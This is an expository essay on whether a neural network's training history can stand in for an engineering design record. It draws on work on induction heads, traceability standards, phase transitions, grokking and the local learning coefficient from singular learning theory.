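# Can the training history of a neural network stand in for a design record?

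## Learned mechanisms and the design record they lack

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It is a young branch of interpretability, the research into what goes on inside such networks. It is needed because people design the training process but not the mechanisms that training produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the capabilities their systems learn, and do not need to understand them to get the capabilities.

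A design record is the set of documents in which engineers explain what each part of a system is for, what it depends on, and which alternatives they rejected and why. If a maintenance programmer wonders why a program contains a particular function, there is a fair chance that somebody chose it deliberately and left a note. Unlike the parts of most engineered systems, the parts of a trained network have no such record, because nobody chose them. But the network has a training history, and a laboratory can keep as much of it as it wants to store. The question is how much of the information in a design record that history can provide.

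### Weights, training and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on a set of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did come next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

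The adjusting procedure is gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ (the gradient) for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size. The computer calculates the gradient on a batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this a very large number of times. The formula doesn't refer to parts or purposes. Any useful mechanism that forms does so because many small steps, each computed to lower the loss on some batch, happened to lead to it.

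During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. Researchers can then run the same test on checkpoints from early, midway and late in training. Engineers can also record the inputs to training. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) lists what they give the training software: a dataset, an architecture (the layout of the network's operations), a loss function, and settings that include random seeds and software versions. Ideally, these inputs uniquely determine the trained network. A laboratory can therefore document what caused a network to turn out as it did more completely than most human projects manage, but this record will not state what any part of the network is for.

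Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that makes the flow of information through it easier to follow. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running sum is called the residual stream. MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel.

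A head uses learned matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, scores how strongly position $i$ will draw on position $j$. Softmax turns these scores into positive fractions $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$, and the head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. In a typical language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

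### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers to study how such models use this machinery. In the two-layer models, they found heads that have a clear and fairly general function and named them induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Given the text "the cat slept and then the", an induction head raises the probability that the next token is "cat", because "cat" followed "the" earlier in the text. Two heads in different layers produce this result.

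The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before, whatever the words are, and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The vector at position two then still encodes "cat", but also that the preceding token was "the". Likewise, the vector at position three encodes "slept" and that the preceding token was "cat".

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position six, its query encodes the current token, "the". Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head added, so the key at position two encodes "preceded by 'the'" and matches the query. The keys at positions three to six encode the preceding tokens "cat", "slept", "and" and "then", and do not match. Nearly all of the head's attention therefore falls on position two. The head copies that position's own token, "cat", and adds to the final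 position a vector that raises the score for "cat" as the next token.

The circuit is useful because of the shift by one place. If the keys encoded each position's own token, the second "the" would match the first "the", and the head would just copy "the" again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual name, K-composition, for this kind of link, in which the output of one head enters the keys of a later head and so changes where the later head attends. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, the only strong link between the layers was K-composition with a single first-layer head.

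It also explains why one layer is not enough. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the vectors at "cat" and at the second "the" initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to put information about the first "the" into the vector at "cat" before any match is possible. The same paper describes an induction head as an ordinary attention head that came to do this job during standard training. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), small transformers trained on an artificial copying task had the same arrangement, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

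*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a head is an induction head by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help here, because no random token makes another more likely. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to earlier tokens that followed an occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). Because this definition is based on behaviour, it applies to large models whose weights are too complex to analyse by hand. In their small models, Elhage and colleagues could also examine the weights directly, and the relevant matrices had the properties that matching and copying require.

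The random-token test also shows that the head applies a general rule rather than a stored table of which words follow which. The rule "if A was followed by B, expect B after the next A" works for any A and B, including in sequences unlike anything in the training data. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning, their term for the way predictions improve as a text gets longer. Their evidence is causal in small attention-only models and mainly correlational in large ones.

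The induction head is a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. It is a favourable case because researchers know its parts, how they are linked and how to test for its presence. Few learned mechanisms are understood this well. If a training history cannot serve as a design record for the induction head, it is unlikely to do so for mechanisms that nobody can yet describe.

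### What a network computes and how it came to compute it

The account of the induction head so far covers only a finished network. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations such a network performs. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main method as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They add that even the first step is difficult, because a single neuron or attention head often does several unrelated things.

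Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network came to compute what it computes. Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed it under that name in a July 2023 forum post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, after a meeting between AI alignment researchers and mathematicians. They took the name from developmental biology, in which researchers understand an organism by following the key steps in its development from the embryo. They did not claim the underlying idea as new, and in a footnote they credited Naomi Saphra, who had already argued for studying models over the course of training, and a 2022 paper by Teehan and colleagues.

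The term has a narrower and a wider sense. In the narrower sense, used in the 2023 proposal, singular learning theory guides the study of training. This is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different weights can give the same function. The proposal centres on phase transitions, which are, loosely, sudden changes during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the narrower sense, classing the field as one of several attempts at a basic theory of how networks learn. The wider sense covers any study of how structure forms inside a network during training, with or without that mathematics, and is the one that matters for a comparison with design records. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives examples of the field's questions, including which developmental stages come before a certain mechanism forms. An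 engineer reads a change log to answer much the same kind of question. The review's standard example of a tool is the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a network's current solution is.

A further argument for studying the training process comes from *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of training dynamics and treats a model as a snapshot of that process. An explanation of the process, unlike an explanation of one set of weights, could cover every model the process produces, and people could use it to intervene during training. This is an advantage if the explanation holds across training runs, which has to be checked case by case.

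Hoogland and colleagues came close to the idea of a design record. They drew on a result in logic, the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a program in a certain simple formal language is the same thing as a transcript of its own construction from basic pieces by fixed rules. They suggested that the history of phase transitions in a network might be an analogue of that transcript. They also acknowledged four ways the project might fail, each corresponding to a flaw in a design record. Only a small share of the important structures might form in distinct transitions, which would leave a log with most entries missing. Transitions might happen so constantly that nobody could sort them, which would make the log too long to use. Each transition might involve most of the network, so that an entry could not be told from a description of the entire system. Or the resulting structures might not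 fit together into an understanding of the whole, like entries with no cross-references.

### What a design record contains

In a 1980s paper on documentation, the software engineers David Parnas and Paul Clements advise that before writing a document, authors should list the questions it must answer. A design record for one part of a system has to answer about seven questions.

| Entry | Question about the part | Where a software team might keep the answer |
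|---|---|---|
| Date | When did it enter the system? | Version history |
| Cause of the change | What prompted its introduction? | Change request or problem report |
| Prerequisites | Which other parts does it depend on? | Table of dependencies |
| Source | Which requirement or other origin does it trace to? | Reference in the code |
| Rejected alternatives | What else could have done the job, and why did the team decide against it? | Notes on the design decision |
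| Present purpose | What is it for now? | Guide to the system's modules |
| Justification | Why is it acceptable as it is? | Argument that the design meets its specification |

The following sections discuss, in order, what research on training can supply for each of these entries when the mechanism is learned. The induction head is the main example.

Some cells are easy to fill, including the one for dependencies. *A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) describes a grid of dependencies in which the entry for programs A and B is "true" exactly when A needs a correct B to work correctly. The entry for the induction head and the previous-token head is "true", and mechanistic interpretability can establish this from the finished network without any training history. The bottom row is for the rationale, the reasons that justify a part's being as it is, and a list of the causes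 that produced the part may or may not include such reasons.

### Traceability and where it breaks

Safety engineering has a strict version of the "source" row, called traceability. Standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices require developers to show how the finished software connects to its requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl describe a typical trace as just a comment above a function that gives a requirement's identifier, such as REQ_123. Engineers usually derive that requirement from a high-level one by splitting the task into components and writing low-level requirements for each. The aviation software standard DO-178C defines a low-level requirement as one from which a programmer can write the code with no further information.

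Engineers tolerate this paperwork because it exposes mistakes. Code that nobody can trace to a requirement may be unnecessary, or it may do something nobody asked for. A requirement with no code attached was probably forgotten. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing neural networks against requirements, explains that developers of critical systems must also trace each test to the requirement for which it gives evidence. Traces also help when a system changes. In a 2017 workshop volume on the subject, Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes a method that follows trace links from a modified component to the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, and marks the parts of the argument that the change affects.

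A neural network lacks the low-level requirements and readable code that a conventional design record would contain. Engineers use a network for a task such as recognising pedestrians because nobody has managed to split the task into steps that a programmer could write down. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could write the low-level requirements, they could implement the function by hand and would not need the network. The loss of these requirements thus comes from the kind of task, and a tidier development process would not restore them. The network also has weights in place of lines of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name this as a hurdle for aviation because people cannot interpret the weights, which limits direct links from requirement to implementation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who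 wrote templates for safety arguments with funding from the British defence laboratory Dstl, say that in practice a trace may reach only an entire network or a broad set of training data.

In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a workshop volume edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where a trace from a requirement should end when the system relies on a neural network. Their example was a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians. They saw three possible endpoints. The trace might end in a "safety cage", conventional software around the network that limits the effects of its errors. It might end in the training examples, such as a million images of people crossing roads. Or it might go inside the network, if somebody could produce a version of it that humans can interpret.

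Later proposals have mostly focused on the data and the training process as a whole. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest adding a document between requirement and dataset that breaks down a vague phrase such as "urban context" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, so that each image has a specific reason to be in the dataset. They would also trace the engineers' decisions by linking each new version of the network to the previous one, with a measurement to show that it is better. They admit that the scheme is easy to cheat, since a developer can present the last attempt as the first. One of the anonymous reviewers whose comments they reprint raised the deeper objection that tracing requirements to data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator, in its guidance, likewise asks developers to document the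 path of every model version from raw data to final network.

These schemes document the team's work well, which is useful to a safety assessor, but they describe nothing smaller than a whole network. An assessor can learn from them why the team added a layer, or why the second dataset has more pictures of roundabouts, but not why a particular head in the trained network copies tokens. The usual record-keeping tools don't fill this gap either. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) finds that they store versions of datasets and models but give little insight into how individual examples shaped the training.

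Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking individual weights to the training examples that influenced them most. They thought software could produce such links automatically, but that a reviewer would gain nothing from them because nobody could interpret the role of a particular neuron. That was a fair reason to give up on the idea in 2018, but it is weaker now for some parts of a network. A reviewer can be told what an induction head does, so a link from it to its origins in training would connect two things that people understand. Whether researchers can establish such links is an empirical question. The 2018 objection was to links that end in something unintelligible, so understanding a mechanism removes the objection only for that mechanism.

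### Records written after the fact

Researchers always reconstruct a developmental account from checkpoints and experiments after the mechanism has formed, and nobody had that account in mind while it was forming. Someone might object that the account therefore can't serve as a design record, because a proper design record comes first and the system is built from it.

Ordinary software does not meet that standard either. Parnas and Clements describe an ideal in which programmers derive a program from its requirements as a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms, and they say that no system has ever been developed that way and probably none ever will be. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the facts they need only during implementation, and some of those facts force them to backtrack. Requirements change for outside reasons, people make mistakes, and people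 get attached to ideas they want to try. Teams reuse code from other projects because it is cheap and good enough, even though nobody would have written it that way for the new one.

Parnas and Clements advise teams to fake an ideal design process by writing the documents it would have produced. When a later change invalidates a document, the team should rewrite it as though the change had been planned from the start. They compare this to mathematics, where a short, clean proof often replaces a convoluted first one before publication. The cleaned-up record is worth having because people use it, as they did with a requirements document for the software of the A-7E aircraft, written in a project meant to demonstrate the method. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and maintainers used it to decide what they could change.

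Safety engineers are also flexible about when traces are added. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that a team might develop everything without traces and add them all at the end. They do not recommend this, but some standards do not prescribe an order, because they require only that the team can justify the final state as coherent. Late reconstruction alone therefore does not disqualify a developmental account.

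The argument supports no more than that. The record that Parnas and Clements want deliberately omits most of the history, because its readers want to understand the programs, "not to relive their discovery". It contains an argument that the design meets its requirements, however the team arrived at it. A developmental account is rich in history but offers no such argument, because there were never any requirements for an induction head to check the result against. People who write a faked record also have an advantage over those who study a neural network, because they took part in the decisions and can usually remember what they were trying to do.

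Parnas and Clements insist that a design record keep one part of the real history, the alternatives that the designers considered and rejected. The record should explain why they considered each one and why they rejected it, because maintainers will wonder about the same options years later. Gradient descent does not consider alternatives in this sense, so a network's record needs a substitute, perhaps a list of the mechanisms that could have formed under slightly different conditions. Parnas and Clements also say that when information is missing, whoever writes the record should note its absence where it belongs and carry on.

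## When a mechanism appears

The simplest entry in a design record is the date a part was added. In ordinary software, the version history records when someone saved the first version containing a function. Training has no such moment because it changes the weights a little at every step. To date a learned mechanism, a researcher has to choose a measurement, run it on the saved checkpoints, and decide what result counts as "present".

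### The induction transition

Olsson and colleagues did this for the induction head in 2022. They followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in the small models). Induction heads appeared in the same window. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, also had a small bump there, where the loss fell faster than it had just before. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the jump in in-context learning.

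The model's predictions changed as induction heads would change them, by copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Afterwards, the model was much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the passage. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

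### Two scores and what they can date

The prefix-matching score measures a single head. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as follows, for a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice:

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

$A_{ij}$ is again the fraction of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. An induction head should attend to position $i-n+1$, which comes just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014 when $n = 50$.

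The prefix-matching score can show when an attention pattern appears in a particular head, but it doesn't test for copying. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. A high score also doesn't establish that the model's predictions on ordinary text depend on the head.

The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The two losses differed by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) before the transition and by about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Because the score measures the whole model, it can show when the model's predictions changed but not which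 part of the network was responsible.

The score is also little help in dating later changes. After the transition it stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same for a two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes it. Olsson and colleagues point out that a constant score does not imply constant mechanisms. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and a further drop of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

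Measuring the same behaviour differently can shift the date. Aoyama and colleagues also recorded how often a model's top prediction was the correct repeated token, and this accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Accuracy doesn't change if the correct token climbs from last place to second among the 50,257 tokens their models chose from.

The same issue underlies a dispute about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how some researchers argue that the jumps are an illusion created by all-or-nothing metrics such as accuracy, while others have found jumps in continuous metrics too. All-or-nothing metrics cannot fully explain the jump for induction heads, because the prefix-matching score is continuous and still rises abruptly.

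### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change and compare it to ice melting. Much of the later literature calls it a phase transition, a term people use for three different things.

Saying that a mechanism appeared suddenly often means only that a measurement followed an S-shaped curve, staying flat, changing steeply for a while, and then going flat again. The in-context learning score behaves like this. The network itself may or may not have changed suddenly.

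A stronger claim is that the internal mechanism itself changed suddenly. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) define a precise version of this, called a dynamical transition, using critical points. These are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero, so training slows down near them. In a dynamical transition, training is near one critical point and later near another, without meeting a third in between. They studied a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs the six. At its main critical points, the weights form the corners of a regular polygon. In some training runs, the loss stayed on a plateau while the weights formed a square, then dropped as the weights rearranged into a pentagon.

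The strict meaning comes from singular learning theory. It concerns the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. Leaving out smaller terms, the posterior after $n$ examples favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the lowest loss in the region and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient there. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, a low loss matters more and more as examples accumulate. At some critical number of examples the posterior switches from a simple region with a higher loss to a more complex region with a lower one. In the tiny network, the theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior they found it between 600 and 700. The quantity that grows here is the number of examples and not the number of training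 steps, so a Bayesian transition has no date in a training log.

Chen and colleagues say that Bayesian and dynamical transitions need not accompany each other. The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon, but they never saw training do the same. They propose that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian one behind it, but their evidence comes from this toy network and was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed. For the induction head, Olsson and colleagues found an S-shaped curve and, in small models with closely spaced checkpoints, a rapid change in the heads, but they did not test whether the posterior switches.

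### Grokking

A behaviour can also appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it grew slowly. The standard example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, over a fairly short stretch, starts to get unseen examples right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

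The finished network does the addition with angles. It turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into rotations, combines them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ with a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is at its maximum. The network uses five values of $k$, called key frequencies. The five waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

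Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much of this circuit was already present at earlier checkpoints. Their restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task on its own. Their excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training pairs, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

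Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses on training and test pairs stayed flat. The circuit was forming, but nobody could have seen it from the network's answers. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised solution.

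A log based on test accuracy would therefore date the mechanism to about epoch 10,000, while one based on excluded loss would show it starting to form at epoch 1,400. Each date is correct for its metric, but an engineer who had only the test curve would look in the wrong part of training for what made the mechanism form.

Progress measures give a better date, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers can't compute the restricted loss, for example, until they know the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. These limits matter little for a record written after training, but they make the measures less useful as a warning during training.

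### Dates in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dated the formation of induction heads in three openly available language models that each use about a billion weights per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. According to Xu, Pythia was trained on the Pile and the other two on DCLM, both of which are text collections. Xu planned to use ten checkpoints per model, but OLMoE had only eight. Xu computed each head's selectivity, which is its attention to the token that an induction head should pick, divided by a baseline for other positions. If the circuit counts as formed once three heads reach a selectivity of 50, it formed by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The number of such heads changed little after that, although other heads later replaced some of them.

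Xu compared when the induction circuit formed with when attention sinks did. Attention sinks are heads that put most of their attention on the first token, regardless of what that token is. Half of all heads had become sinks by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, about 11 and 21 times as many tokens as the induction circuit took. Xu concludes that the two are separate transitions in the models trained on DCLM.

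Each of these dates belongs to the first checkpoint that passed the threshold. The event itself happened somewhere between that checkpoint and the one before, so Xu's checkpoints give ranges:

| Model | Three induction heads (billion tokens) | Half of heads are sinks (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 to 6.3 | 80 to 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 to 23 | 117 to 264 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 or earlier | 104 to 419 |

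The figure for OLMoE is just the first checkpoint its developers published. In Pythia, a side measurement by Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125 at about 2.1 billion tokens, so induction was well under way before the 6 billion tokens given in the main results. In OLMo, two of the three heads in the final circuit had already passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens. The dates are therefore poor evidence that DCLM delays induction heads. The models also differ in architecture, and Xu had only one training run of each.

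The order of events is more certain than the dates. Even if the induction circuit formed at the latest point in its range and the sinks at the earliest point in theirs, the sinks formed at least five times later in both DCLM models. But this depends on the share of heads required to say that sinks have formed. If a tenth is enough, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of about two, and in Pythia both events fall at the same checkpoint. The separation is clearest in OLMo, where sinks went from 7% to 70% of heads between two consecutive checkpoints, long after the induction heads had formed.

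Checkpoint spacing also limits the 2022 result. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for each small model, about one every 50 million tokens. For each large model they had only about 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. One checkpoint fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so they had almost no detail inside the window where the changes were supposed to coincide. They acknowledge that a coincidence is weaker evidence at this resolution.

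Training settings move the date as well. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of text sequences in each update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). They found that the prefix-matching score starts to climb after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

tokens. Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Under this formula, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 delays the climb about ninefold when the clock counts tokens, but brings it forward to just over a quarter of the updates when the clock counts updates. A date therefore needs a unit, and two models' dates are hard to compare without their training settings.

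For Pythia, which uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. This fits Xu's measurements of Pythia's strongest induction head, whose selectivity rose from 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens to 3.9 at 1.07 billion. The head's participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which its output varies across test inputs, rose earlier, from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. That ratio also rises in heads that become attention sinks, so it shows when the head began to specialise but not when induction began.

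### From a date to a cause

Engineers use the dates in a version history to order events and narrow the search for a cause. Dates for learned mechanisms can be used the same way, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Olsson and colleagues reduced the weight decay of their small models at about 5 billion tokens, after the transition, so that change did not trigger it. Dates alone cannot rule out the learning-rate warm-up, a gradual increase in step size over the first 1.5 billion tokens, because it overlaps the transition. They also cannot rule out something in the text, since all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Olsson and colleagues checked this by training some small models on a different dataset, made up only of books, and saw the same transition.

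Two changes can coincide precisely in training without one causing the other. Induction heads might cause in-context learning to improve suddenly, or something else might cause both. For example, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model might at that point learn to combine layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. Because timing alone could not distinguish these explanations, they altered the architecture to let each key mix in the key of the preceding token, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

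When the experiment made induction heads easier to form, the jump in in-context learning moved, which supports a causal link, most strongly in small models. The original dates were only a guide to where to look. They also don't show which data mattered, since the examples that contributed most to forming the head need not be concentrated around the time it appeared. Explaining why training replaced one solution with another at that point requires further experiments or a theory of what causes such changes.

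## Why training moves from one stage to the next

A software team records the reason for a change in a change request or a problem report. For example, somebody rewrote the login page because users could not log in. For a learned mechanism, one can always answer that the change lowered the loss. Because that answer fits every case, it can't explain why a small language model first learned pairs of tokens and common short sequences, and formed an induction head only after thousands of steps. A useful answer has to explain why training moved from one solution to another, and why it did so then and not earlier.

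Singular learning theory offers an explanation based on the trade-off between loss and complexity, which makes the Bayesian posterior switch from one solution to another. Making this precise requires a measure of how complex a particular setting of the weights is. The number of weights is not an adequate measure, because a network with three million weights may effectively use far fewer.

### Complexity as volume

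A setting of the weights is degenerate if some small changes to it leave the loss unchanged. For example, if a network multiplies one neuron's output by zero, the weights feeding into that neuron can take any value without changing the predictions. Neural networks have a lot of degeneracy, and the more degenerate a solution is, the less precisely its weights need to be specified.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) puts a number on this. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Start from a minimum of the loss and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume of this set, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor it shrinks as

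$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. In a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so the exponent is 1. In a sum like this, each weight with a squared term contributes ½ to the LLC. A weight that has no effect contributes nothing, and a weight with a fourth power contributes ¼, because small changes in it barely change the loss.

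| Loss near the minimum | Weights | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$ | 3 | 3/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, with $w_3$ unused | 3 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ | 3 | 1 |
| $w_1^2\, w_2^4$ | 2 | 1/4 |

The LLC measures how quickly the volume around a minimum shrinks as the tolerance is reduced, not how steep the valley is. Replacing $w_1^2$ with $100\,w_1^2$ makes the valley narrower but doesn't change the rate at which the volume shrinks, so the LLC stays the same. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved. Halving the tolerance leaves about a thousandth of the volume if the LLC is 10, and about a billionth if it is 30.

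### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead jiggle the weights around a checkpoint $w^*$ and see how much the loss rises:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\bar{L} - L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L(w^*)$ is the loss at the checkpoint, $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of weights sampled nearby, and $n$ is the number of examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses, and Lau and colleagues set it to $1/\ln n$. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise.

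Noise in the weights raises the loss only in directions that affect it. If the loss depends on a weight quadratically and the pull towards the checkpoint is weak, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$ however steep the curve is. This is because the sampler moves less far from the checkpoint where the curve is steeper. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives ½, the same contribution as in the volume definition.

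Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations between layers. These are among the few cases where theorists have worked out the true LLC, and the estimates matched it in networks with up to 100 million weights. They had no true value for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared estimates under different training settings. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images.

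The estimate also depends on how large a neighbourhood is used. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that a larger neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it, because the most degenerate point in the neighbourhood determines the value. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore make sense only if the sampling settings stay the same.

### When a better fit becomes worth its complexity

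With the LLC in hand, the theory can compare two solutions. Its yardstick is the free energy of a region of weights, which is minus the logarithm of the region's share of the Bayesian posterior, up to a constant that is the same for every region. A lower free energy means a more probable region. Watanabe's formula for it, without the smaller terms, is the expression that decides Bayesian transitions:

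$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

The term $nL$ measures how poorly a region fits the data. Each example multiplies the probability of a region by about $e^{-L}$, so a region with a higher loss becomes less probable with every example, relative to one with a lower loss.

The term $\lambda \ln n$ is a penalty for complexity. With $n$ examples, we can hardly distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The weights that still look as good as the best one therefore fill a volume proportional to $(1/n)^{\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of $(1/n)^{\lambda}$ is $\lambda \ln n$. A complex solution has a larger penalty because fewer of the weights near it work about as well.

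Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 30.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 687 | A |
| 9,118 | 4,650 | 4,650 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 48,345 | B |

At 1,000 examples, B's better fit gives it an advantage of 20 units over A, but its extra complexity carries a penalty of 138. At 100,000 examples, the advantage is 2,000 units and the penalty only 230. The two balance where $0.02\,n = 20 \ln n$, at about 9,118 examples. Between roughly 8,860 and 9,380 examples, the odds move from 100 to 1 in favor of A to 100 to 1 in favor of B, so a steady increase in evidence can produce a sudden change of solution.

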